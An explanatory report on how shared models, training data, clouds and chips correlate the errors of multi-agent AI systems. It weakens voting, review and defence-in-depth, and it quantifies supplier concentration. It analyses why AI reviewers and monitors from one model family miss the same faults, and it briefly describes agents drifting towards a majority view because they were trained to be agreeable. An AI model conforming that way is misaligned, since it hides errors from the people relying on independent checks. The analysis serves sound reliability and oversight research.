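# How far shared models, data and providers limit the independence of multi-agent AI systems

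## What independence means when several AI agents work together

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on connected tasks and can affect what the others do or know. Organisations build such systems to divide up long jobs and to catch mistakes, with one agent doing the work and others checking it. Checking works best when the agents make mistakes on different tasks. Whether they do depends a good deal on what they share, which may be a model, the data used to build it, a supplier of computing power, or all of these.

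Agents bought from different vendors can still make the same mistake or fail at the same time. Suppose an online shop buys one agent to write its software, another to review it and a third to test it. The three vendors compete with each other and have separate owners, engineers and contracts, but their agents all run on the same model, which a fourth company trained. The shop asks for a feature that lets customers return goods within 30 days of delivery, but its request does not say whether the 30 days run from the order or the delivery. The writing agent's code counts from the order. The reviewing agent interprets the request the same way and approves the code, and the testing agent's tests also count from the order, so they all pass. A week later, the model company's servers go down for an afternoon and all three agents stop working.

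### Agents, models and the companies behind them

An AI agent is an AI model together with the instructions, tools and memory that let it carry out a task over several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes those steps as a loop in which the agent plans, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The model does the planning, and ordinary software around it, called a harness or scaffold, turns its output into actions such as editing a file. A vendor can therefore sell an agent without training a model, and many do. Nearly all of the 30 prominent agents examined in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rely on three model families.

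Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into stages. Pre-training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other content. Post-training then refines it with narrower sets of examples and with rewards for good outputs. Engineers often use the term "base model" only for the network before post-training. For asking what agents share, it is more useful to apply the term more widely, to the trained network that an agent runs on and that many other products may run on too.

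A derivative model is made by training an existing model further or altering its weights in some other way. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that each trained OpenAI models further on their own legal documents. Customers see two legal products, but both are built on one developer's models. Models that share no weights can also come to resemble each other through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

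The developer is the organisation that trains a model. The provider supplies the model, or the computing service it needs, to those who build and run agents. One company often does both, but the developer and provider can be different companies. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. According to one of their records, ByteDance, the Chinese internet company, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud. Here OpenAI is the developer and Microsoft is the provider. A buyer that considers only the company invoicing it will overlook its dependence on the developer.

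### The layers that agents can share

Developers can share data and suppliers before they train a model. Competing developers may train on much of the same public text and hire the same contractor to label their data. Cen and colleagues' records show Scale AI, a data-labelling company, working for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The next layer is the base model, which the shop's three agents share. Post-training comes after that, and two models trained on the same examples and rewards can develop the same habits.

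A vendor then adds instructions, search services, connections to other software, and filters that block harmful inputs. Agents can share these without sharing a model. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) mention agents from different vendors that use one connector framework. They also give the reverse case, in which a large cloud model and its distilled version on a small device belong to one family but run on different hosts.

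Agents also depend on a physical supply chain, because they run in cloud data centres, which need chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, divides chip production into design software, memory, packaging, lithography (printing the circuits) and fabrication, with electricity and minerals further upstream. Two agents that share no models, data or cloud provider may still depend on the same chip factory.

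*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) considers a case close to the shop's, in which one family of models writes software, defends it and attacks it to find flaws. According to the paper, a different vendor means a different training procedure and, to some extent, a different model lineage, but the training data typically still overlaps. This assumes that vendors train their own models. The shop's vendors do not, so its agents differ only in their instructions, their tools and the software around the model.

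Those differences can still matter. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) argues for comparing complete configurations, including memory and interaction history, rather than models alone. Sharing is a matter of degree, and a list of shared components cannot by itself show how often two agents will fail together.

### Independence in the statistical sense

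Two events are statistically independent when learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. For the shop, this would mean that a mistake by the writing agent on some task makes a mistake by the reviewing agent on the same task neither more nor less likely. The two failure rates then multiply:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails)

Suppose one agent reviews another's work, and each fails on 10% of tasks. If their failures are independent, both fail on 10% × 10% = 1% of tasks. If they always fail together, both fail on 10%, and the reviewer catches none of the other agent's failures. Most real pairs presumably fall somewhere between, depending on how strongly their errors correlate. A designer can in principle do better than independence, and get the rate below 1%, if one agent tends to succeed on the tasks where the other fails.

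Independence also has other meanings, which are easy to confuse. IEEE Standard 1012, which covers software verification, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence between those who build a system and those who check it. Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls agents independent because each works from its own local information, with no automatic view of the whole task. That usage is reasonable in computing, but it does not imply that the agents' errors are independent. The teams in the paper's experiments had up to five agents running on a single base model.

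Statistical independence is also a property of a pair of agents on a set of tasks, not of a single agent. The same reviewing agent may be independent of one writing agent and closely correlated with another. Two agents that fail independently on billing software may fail together on medical records.

### Why agents agree

When the shop's agents agree, they may all be right. Two agents that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right on 81% of tasks. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of a shared fault, and looking at the mistakes is more informative. Tieman and Markou compared 38 language models and excluded from their measure every pair of answers in which both models were correct.

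Some tasks are hard for every agent. If one task in five is hard, and each agent fails on half of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones, then each agent fails on 10% of all tasks, as before. Even if two agents' failures on each hard task are independent, both fail on a quarter of the hard tasks. That is 5% of all tasks, five times the 1% that multiplying their overall failure rates would give. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the theory of this effect for conventional software, long before language models. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment that supported it, in which Knight and Leveson found that 27 programs people had written separately to one specification failed together far more often than independence predicts.

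A single fault can also make several agents fail at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. In the shop example, the fault is the model's tendency to count the 30 days from the order. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a coding model and a reviewing model from one family as "two samples from the same prior", meaning two draws from one set of built-in tendencies.

It is difficult to separate the effects of a hard task from those of a common cause, since models with the same training also tend to find the same things hard. Ghanem proposes a test that helps, which compares how often the reviewing agent misses the writing agent's own faults with how often it misses faults that someone else has planted. If it misses the writing agent's faults more often, the two agents' failures are correlated. The planted faults need to be about as hard to find as the real ones, or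 a difference in difficulty will look like a common cause.

Copying can produce agreement even between agents that run on different models. If the reviewing agent receives the writing agent's explanation along with the code, it may adopt an error in the explanation. Reid and colleagues distinguish copying from agreement caused by a shared model. They attribute copying to conformity: developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and in a group of agents this makes the models drift towards whatever view the majority appears to hold. Hiding the agents' answers from each other can prevent copying, but it doesn't prevent a misreading that every instance of the same model would produce on its own.

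Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tried to measure separately what a fresh start and a different model contribute by planting 46 faults in three software services. A verifying agent that started without the building agent's conversation or files detected more of these faults than the building agent's own tests did. Using a verifier from another provider did not improve detection further. This result supports separating the agents' information before paying for a second model, but it does not settle the shop's problem. The building agent's programs in this study were correct, but its tests did not cover some of their behaviour. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about what happens when builder and verifier misread a request in the same way.

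### Wrong answers and loss of service

The shop's two incidents also differ in how the agents failed. In the returns feature, all three agents kept working but produced a wrong result, while in the outage they produced nothing. Bengio and colleagues count both as malfunctions, which they define to include incorrect outputs and operational disruption. Staufer and colleagues list service outages and safety regressions (updates that make a model less safe) as separate dangers of relying on a few models. An outage is obvious, but a wrong answer that all three agents agree on looks like a success until someone outside the system notices the error.

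The two kinds of failure come from different kinds of sharing, so fixing one may not fix the other. If the shop ran its reviewing agent on the same model in a second company's cloud, review could continue through an outage at the first, but the agent would still approve the faulty returns feature. If the shop switched the reviewing agent to another developer's model in the same data centre, the agent might question the 30 days, but a power failure there would still stop everything.

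| Shared layer | How it can lead to the same wrong answer | How it can stop several agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same gaps, misconceptions or planted examples enter several models | Rarely does |
| Base model | Every agent has the same blind spots | The developer withdraws the model |
| Post-training | The same habits appear in every agent, including any that an update introduces | An update makes the model refuse a type of task |
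| Instructions and tools | The same false search result or malicious text reaches every agent | A common tool or connector breaks down |
| Cloud | Rarely does | An outage, or too little capacity |
| Chips | Rarely does, though a hardware fault can corrupt calculations | A shortage or export ban limits new capacity, usually over months |

### Arguments that need independence

Several common arguments for using more than one agent or supplier depend on their failures being at least partly independent. Designers who let agents vote expect right answers to match and wrong ones to differ. Mutual review relies on one agent catching what another misses. Safety engineers use several safeguards so that if one fails, others still work. Bengio and colleagues call this defence-in-depth and define it as requiring "multiple layers of independent safeguards". A similar argument about markets is that a service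 with many suppliers will survive the failure of any one of them.

Voting and review protect against wrong answers, while having several suppliers to choose from mainly protects against loss of service. Layered safeguards are exposed to both problems, because an attack gets past a filter that misclassifies it or is offline.

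## How correlated errors reduce the value of adding agents

The case for voting among agents goes back to the jury theorem of the French mathematician Condorcet, from 1785. It concerns a jury that decides a yes-or-no question by majority. Suppose every juror has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the jurors' errors are independent. The majority vote of three or more jurors (an odd number, to avoid ties) is then right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is instead right less than half the time, the majority does worse than a single juror, and enlarging the jury makes it worse still.

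Suppose the online shop replaces its reviewing agent with five, each of which gives the wrong verdict on 10% of tasks, and follows the majority. The majority is wrong when three, four or five agents are wrong. There are ten ways to pick three wrong agents out of five, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five, so with independent errors:

P(majority wrong) = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

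That is 0.86%, less than a tenth of one agent's error rate. With 21 such agents, the majority would be wrong on about one task in 740,000.

### When some errors have a common cause

A simple mixture model shows what happens without independence. On a fraction ρ of tasks, all the agents share one outcome, as if a single agent had answered for everyone. On the other tasks their errors are independent. If p is each agent's error rate, then:

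P(majority wrong) = (1 − ρ) × P(majority wrong if independent) + ρ × p

In this model, ρ is also the correlation between any two agents' errors. For the shop's five agents, the majority's error rate rises from 0.86% at ρ = 0 to about 1.8% at ρ = 0.1 and 5.4% at ρ = 0.5. Adding agents shrinks only the first term, so the error rate can't fall below ρ × p, which is 1% at ρ = 0.1.

The floor matters most to designers who want very low error rates. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to a voting system that aims for no more than 3.4 errors per million tasks. Because of an algebraic mistake, they conclude that 11 agents with a 5% error rate could meet the target even at a correlation of about 0.99. At ρ = 0.99, the floor alone is nearly 50,000 errors per million. Eleven agents miss the target even if they are fully independent, and 13 meet it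 only if ρ stays below about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between agents from different model families at about 0.08, which by the same formula means at least 4,000 errors per million.

The same reasoning applies to review. If three reviewing agents each miss 20% of faults, all three will miss the same fault 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent, and 6.6% of the time if ρ = 0.3. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DIANOIA*, derive this floor for a system in which agents propose, review and combine solutions. When they went from one reviewer to three on a set of short programming problems, accuracy rose only from 84.6% to 85.8%, while the system processed about 2.6 times as much text. Correlated errors among the reviewers could explain the small gain, but so could other parts of the system, such as the later step that decides what to do with the reviews.

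### The effective number of agents

Agents may also produce numbers, such as risk scores, which a designer averages. Suppose each agent's error has variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter) and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n agents combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

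The average of m independent agents would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of agents:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the number of agents n grows, the number of independent agents they are equivalent to approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.5, five agents are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and a hundred to 1.98, and no number of agents is equivalent to more than two. The table compares these values with the mixture model's results for agents that each err 10% of the time.

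| Correlation ρ | 5 agents are worth | 21 agents are worth | Ceiling | Majority of 5 is wrong | Majority of 21 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 21 | None | 0.86% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7 | 10 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 | 5.4% | 5.0% |

The effective number describes only scatter. If every agent overestimates every risk by ten points, the average is also ten points too high, whatever ρ is. The formula also assumes all pairs have the same correlation, but a real group might contain three agents on one model and two on another.

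### What a pairwise correlation leaves open

Two groups of agents can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but very different results when they vote. Take three agents that each err 10% of the time, with ρ = 0.5 for every pair. The mixture model gives a majority error of 6.4%, but other patterns of failure with the same error rates and correlations give anything from 5.5% to 14.5%. At the upper end, the agents mostly fail two at a time, which is enough for a wrong majority, and a single agent would do better. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that the failure rate of a two-out-of-three vote also depends on how often all three agents fail at once, which pairwise figures don't measure.

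If the designer knows only each agent's failure rate, the possibilities are wider still. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, named after two mathematicians, give the full range for n agents with failure rates p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ the smallest of p₁ … pₙ

Two agents that each fail on 10% of tasks can both fail on anywhere from 0% to 10% of them. A similar argument applies to the shop's five-agent vote. The five agents together average half a failure per task, and the majority is wrong only when at least three fail, so the vote can be wrong on at most one task in six. This worst case of 16.7% is again higher than a single agent's 10% failure rate.

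Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a workflow that needs all four of its agents to succeed, where each agent succeeds 75% of the time. If the agents were independent, the workflow would succeed 32% of the time. Without assuming independence, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 75%. Measuring how often the agents succeed together narrows this range and can support a useful guaranteed minimum, still without assuming independence.

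Positive correlation between agents' errors helps when a job needs every agent to succeed. If a job needs two agents and each succeeds 90% of the time, independent agents finish it 81% of the time, while agents that always fail together finish it 90% of the time. Correlation makes the system less reliable when one agent is supposed to make up for another's failure.

### The experiment with 27 programs

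Engineers tested the independence assumption on ordinary software long before language models could write code. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program to the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces the method to a 1978 proposal. The idea comes from hardware, where redundancy works because duplicate parts tend to wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this success may not carry over to software, which fails because of design faults rather than wear.

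*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million tests. Six versions never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. Yet at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the tests, and as many as eight failed on some. Independent failures would have coincided far less often. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, quotes the conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

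Supporters of N-version programming criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment. The two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. Even with that hypothesis rejected, three versions could still be better than one. The experiment also used only one problem, and they limited their conclusion to it.

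Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, attribute the joint failures to similar readings of ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and programmers' similar ways of reasoning. The shop's agents failed for the first of these reasons when they all counted the 30 days from the order. The human programmers shared no base model, but they had similar training and the same specification.

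Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required failure rates are extremely low, no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 100 million runs. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300 million runs without a joint failure.

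### Why hard inputs make separate versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee's theory of 1985 puts the effect of hard tasks, described earlier, into a formula. For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on it. One version's overall failure rate is the average of θ. If two authors work independently, the probability that both versions fail on x is θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives:

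P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the joint failure rate the agents would have if their errors were independent. The second is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. In the earlier example, where agents fail on half of the hardest fifth of tasks and on nothing else, the two terms are 1% and 4%, which add up to the 5% joint failure rate. The error correlation is 0.44, even though task difficulty is the only cause of failure the agents share.

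Voting does not reduce errors in this case. Each agent has a 50% chance of failing on a hard task, so a majority of five also fails half the time, and the overall error rate stays at 10%. The mixture model with the same correlation of 0.44 gives 4.9%. If the hard tasks were rarer but worse, say one in eight with an 80% chance of failure, each agent would still err on 10% of tasks, but the majority of five would err on 11.8%. Condorcet's theorem applies separately to each kind of task, and adding voters raises the error rate on tasks where most agents fail.

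These figures assume that all the wrong agents vote for the same wrong answer, which is always true in a yes-or-no decision. When a task has many possible answers, the wrong votes may split, leaving the right answer with the most votes.

The result also applies to repeated runs of one language model. Patel and colleagues justify their independence assumption partly by giving each run a different random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices. Different seeds can make the runs independent on any one task, but because they don't change how hard each task is for the model, failures across many tasks still cluster on the hard ones.

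Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to versions that people write by deliberately different methods. The two methods, A and B, may find different inputs hard, so each has its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive when the methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative when one tends to do well where the other does badly. Suppose methods A and B each fail half the time on one fifth of tasks and never on the rest. If the difficult tasks are the same for both, the joint failure rate is 5%. If the two sets overlap only as much as chance would produce, it is 1%, and if they do not overlap, it is zero. Deliberately diverse methods can therefore fail together less often than independent ones, but only if different tasks are difficult for each. Choosing models with different names or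 owners does not establish this.

### Measuring shared errors in language models

Researchers usually measure correlated errors by giving models the same test questions. The simplest measures, several of which Bhardwaj and colleagues use, need only a record of which questions each model got wrong. The overlap is the number of tasks that both agents fail divided by the number that at least one fails. The phi coefficient is the error correlation ρ, calculated from passes and failures. The odds ratio is the odds that one agent fails when the other has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the other has succeeded. It equals 1 if the failures are independent. For the two agents that each fail on half of the hardest fifth of tasks, the overlap is 33%, phi is 0.44 and the odds ratio is 17.

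Nogueira and colleagues instead count joint failures and compare the count with the number expected by chance. If one program fails 10 of 100 tests and another fails 20, the expected number of tests that both fail by chance is 10 × 20 / 100 = 2. The researchers also calculate "redundancy effectiveness", the actual improvement from voting divided by the improvement expected if failures were independent.

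On multiple-choice questions, it also matters which wrong answer the models choose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer on questions that both get wrong. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On a second set of questions, most of which have ten options, the chance level is 12.7%. This measure does not reflect how often both models are wrong. Two models might always choose the same wrong answer when both fail, but fail together so rarely that each is a good check on the other. On yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, the measure is always 100% and therefore useless.

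Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define a broader measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It builds on an older measure, error consistency, which counts how often two models are both right or both wrong and subtracts the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. According to Goel and colleagues, error consistency wrongly counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident the models are.

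CAPA therefore uses the probability that each model assigns to every option:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement assumes that each model gives the correct option its average probability and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models answer two questions with two options each. The first model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 to option one, and the second assigns 0.7 and 0.6. Option one is correct on the first question and wrong on the second. Observed agreement is 0.61 and chance agreement about 0.51, so CAPA is 0.21. Error consistency is 1, because both models are right on the first question and wrong on the second.

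CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. Tieman and Markou object that someone who wants a backup needs to know what happens when a model fails. For their alternative, correlated wrong-answer agreement (CWA), they have each model answer every question five times and pair each answer from one model with each from the other, which makes 25 pairs per question. CWA is the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong and identical, out of all pairs in which at least one is wrong. Suppose that on one question, one model gives wrong answer C three times and is right twice, while the other gives C twice, wrong answer D once and is right twice. Six pairs match on C. Both answers are right in four pairs, which leaves 21 with at least one wrong answer, so CWA is 6/21, or 29%. For a full set of questions, they add up the pairs over all questions before dividing.

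Tieman and Markou then adjust CWA for chance in the same way as CAPA, but with a different chance level. Their chance level is the probability that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, multiplied by the rate at which other models' wrong answers to the same questions match.

### What can distort the measures

Adjusting for chance does not remove the effect of hard questions. Both error consistency and CAPA calculate chance agreement from each model's average performance, as if every question were equally hard. The two agents in the example with the hardest fifth of tasks score 0.44 on error consistency, although nothing connects them except the tasks. CWA has the same weakness, because its chance level uses overall error rates. Of the tasks that at least one of these two agents gets wrong, both would get 33% wrong, against an expected 5%. Nogueira and colleagues reduce the problem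 by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rises only slightly on harder questions. They take this as evidence that difficulty does not explain why more capable models make more similar mistakes, but difficulty could still have some effect on the scores themselves.

Tempting wrong options can also make unrelated models look alike. If 80% of all wrong answers to a question go to one option and 10% to each of two others, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong answer 66% of the time when both are wrong. The chance level that Kim and colleagues use would be 33%, and CAPA also assumes that the wrong options are equally tempting. CWA is better here because its chance level comes from the wrong answers that other models gave. But CWA understates the correlation between models if nearly all of them choose the popular option because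 they learned the same misconception from the same web pages, since it treats that popularity as a feature of the question.

When an answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to have made the same error. Suppose 20 test questions have faulty keys and two models answer all of them correctly. If the models also make 100 real joint errors and agree on a third of them by chance, their measured agreement when both are wrong is 44%. If they improve until only 20 real joint errors remain, that figure rises to 67%, even though the models have become no more alike. Faulty keys can therefore exaggerate any tendency for better models to make more similar mistakes. They raise CWA in the same way. In CAPA they leave observed agreement unchanged, but they make accurate models look less accurate, which lowers chance agreement and raises the score. Human ratings can cause a similar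 problem. Kim and colleagues also compare how far models' ratings of job applicants differ from a person's, so any mistake by that person affects every model's apparent error.

Unequal error rates mostly distort the measures in the opposite direction. Suppose one agent fails on 10% of tasks, and a weaker one fails on those tasks and another 30%. The weaker agent can never catch the stronger one's mistakes. Yet the overlap is 25%, phi is 0.41 and error consistency is 0.29, because the weaker agent also fails on many tasks that the stronger one gets right. CWA cannot exceed 25% either. Agreement when both are wrong avoids this problem because it ignores tasks on which only one agent fails.

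Differences in error rates limit how much two models' failures can overlap, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found that this can reverse a comparison. They paired one model with a weaker model from the same vendor, and then with a model from a different vendor that failed about as often as it did. The overlap was 74% for the first pair and 79% for the second, so failures appeared more alike across vendors than within one. The odds ratio, which differences in error rates do not limit in this way, did not differ significantly between the pairs.

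## How few companies supply the models, clouds and chips behind AI agents

The measures in the previous section compare two particular agents. For a whole market, it also matters how often two agents share a supplier, which depends on how many suppliers there are and how evenly customers are spread among them. Both vary by layer of the supply chain. Dozens of companies sell agents, but only a few train the models most of those agents run on, and one manufacturer in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips.

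### The chance that two users share a supplier

Economists often measure supply concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. Suppose four suppliers serve 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of users, and each user has only one supplier. If two users are picked at random, the chance that both have the first supplier is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding the chances for all four gives:

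HHI = 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

Two users picked at random therefore have a 30% chance of sharing a supplier. Dividing 1 by the index gives 3.3, the number of equally large suppliers that would produce the same chance.

The index also links market shares to correlated errors. In a large group of agents picked at random from the market, the average correlation between two agents' errors is:

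average ρ = HHI × ρ (same supplier) + (1 − HHI) × ρ (different suppliers)

If ρ is 0.5 for agents with the same supplier and 0.1 for the rest, the average in this example is 0.22. The effective number of agents then can't exceed 1/0.22, or about 4.5, however many agents there are. The limit would be 10 if no two agents had the same supplier, and 2 if they all did.

Published market figures rarely fit this calculation exactly. It requires shares of users or agents, but most figures are based on revenue, product counts or survey answers. Many users also have more than one supplier.

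### Agent products and the models they run on

The 2025 AI Agent Index is the most detailed public record of which models agent products use. Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidates with the help of language models, checked the list against other databases and consulted two experts on Chinese products. They kept the 30 that met their criteria on 31 December 2025. Each product had to work with little human oversight, pursue complex goals, act on its surroundings through tools and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general work. Finally, it had to be popular or come from a prominent developer. Popular products had at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Prominent developers were worth at least $1 billion or had joined certain industry safety or transparency initiatives.

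Twelve of the 30 products are chat applications, five work mainly through a web browser and 13 automate office work. OpenAI makes five of the 30, Google three and Anthropic two, and companies incorporated in China make another five. Companies such as Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and Perplexity make the remaining 15. Staufer and colleagues found that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developers run their own proprietary models. Most of the other products rely mainly on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. They also write that "nearly all" the indexed agents rely on these three families, which is a little too strong, because at most 25 of the 30 can if the five Chinese products run on Chinese models.

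The HHI measures overlap that isn't visible from product names. The 30 products come from 22 companies, so two products picked at random have the same maker only about 7% of the time. If the 15 products from other companies each run on one of the three American model families, two random products share a family at least 24% of the time. With the correlations assumed above, that lowers the maximum effective number of agents from about eight to about five.

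These shares count every product equally, so ChatGPT counts no more than a little-used office tool. The selection rules also favour large companies and leave out specialised agents, such as those that only write code or analyse legal documents. The researchers relied on public information and did not test the products. Nine of the 30 products let users choose between models from several providers, so someone who knows which product a customer uses may still not know which model it is running. Twenty support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, though two products can follow it without using the same company's connectors.

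### What surveys of buyers show

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) presents a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. The 118 firms that responded each named up to three outside suppliers of cloud services, three of models and three of data. The three most frequently named suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of mentions for cloud services, 44% for models and 33% for data. The share for models had been 18% in 2022.

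These percentages are shares of the names listed, so a firm that uses a supplier's model for one small chatbot counts as much as a firm that uses it in a hundred systems. In 2024, "model" also covered much more than language models. Foundation models, the large general-purpose kind that agents run on, accounted for only 17% of the firms' uses of AI, while gradient boosting, an older statistical technique, accounted for 32%.

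The regulators published a newer edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October, covering 196 firms. According to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the three largest cloud and computing suppliers now account for 79% of reported relationships. The three largest suppliers of models through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's model, account for 54%.

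Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two editions, so the difference between 44% and 54% may not reflect a real rise in the concentration of models. Most of the detailed findings also come from only 105 firms that completed the full survey. Generative AI, which includes language models, now makes up 56% of the reported systems, and firms often buy it from a few large developers. The shift towards generative AI could therefore raise the overall figure even if each kind of model were no more concentrated than before.

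Counting supplier names also misses some of the overlap between firms that use several suppliers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of industry respondents use OpenAI's models, 57% use Google's, 35% use Anthropic's and 15% use those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. These figures add up to 183%, so many firms use at least two of the four. As shares of that total, they are 42%, 31%, 19% and 8%, close to the 40, 30, 20 and 10 in the earlier example, and they give an HHI of 0.31. But two firms picked at random would both use OpenAI 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58). If firms chose each supplier independently of the others, two firms would have at least one of the four in common about 75% of the time.

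Firms that use several models are more likely to have a supplier in common, but each can also become less dependent on that supplier, though only if it can move its work to another model. Many may not be able to. In a poll of 500 American executives by Zapier, which sells an automation service, 47% expected their company to stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut down the next day, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Lewis Silkin notes that many British financial firms regard their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority have tested a plan for leaving them.

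There is some evidence that large customers are spreading their purchases across more developers. The research company Evident tracks the AI projects that the world's largest banks disclose. According to Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals*, Evident found that OpenAI's share of these projects fell from about half to about a third by the end of 2025, as the banks turned increasingly to Anthropic, Google and others. This makes the banks less dependent on one developer, but many still rely on the same three model families.

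### Open-weight models and their derivatives

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model or train it further. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have released many of the leading open-weight models. A company that runs its own copy does not need the developer's servers, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. Some of the 15% of financial firms that use DeepSeek may lack this protection because they reach the model through DeepSeek's own service or a cloud provider.

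Open weights also make it easy to sell one base model under many names. Suppose ten companies download the same model, train it further on their own data and each win a tenth of a market. The HHI is 0.10 when calculated by company but 1 when calculated by base model. Download figures do not reliably measure how much each base model is used, since one copy may serve thousands of users and another none.

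### Cloud services

Synergy Research Group, which tracks cloud revenue, put the world market for cloud infrastructure at $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

The cloud market is becoming slightly more even. Over the year, Amazon lost three percentage points of market share, Microsoft lost one and Google gained three, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). Their combined share fell from 62% to 61%, and their contribution to the HHI fell from 0.141 to 0.129. Oracle and Alibaba have 4% each, SpaceX has 3% through its AI business, and Anthropic and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave have 2% each. Including these five companies brings the HHI to about 0.13, equivalent to between seven and eight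 suppliers of equal size. SpaceX and Anthropic had never been in Synergy's top ten before, according to Haranas' *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

By this measure, cloud services look less concentrated than models. But only about a third of the revenue comes from AI-specific services, and the rest from things like storage and ordinary web hosting. The surveys of financial firms also give higher figures. The three largest clouds account for 79% of the relationships in the Bank of England's 2026 survey and serve more than 80% of industry respondents in Cambridge's. A firm can spend most of its cloud budget with a small company and still need Amazon for one essential task.

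### Labs that rent from their rivals

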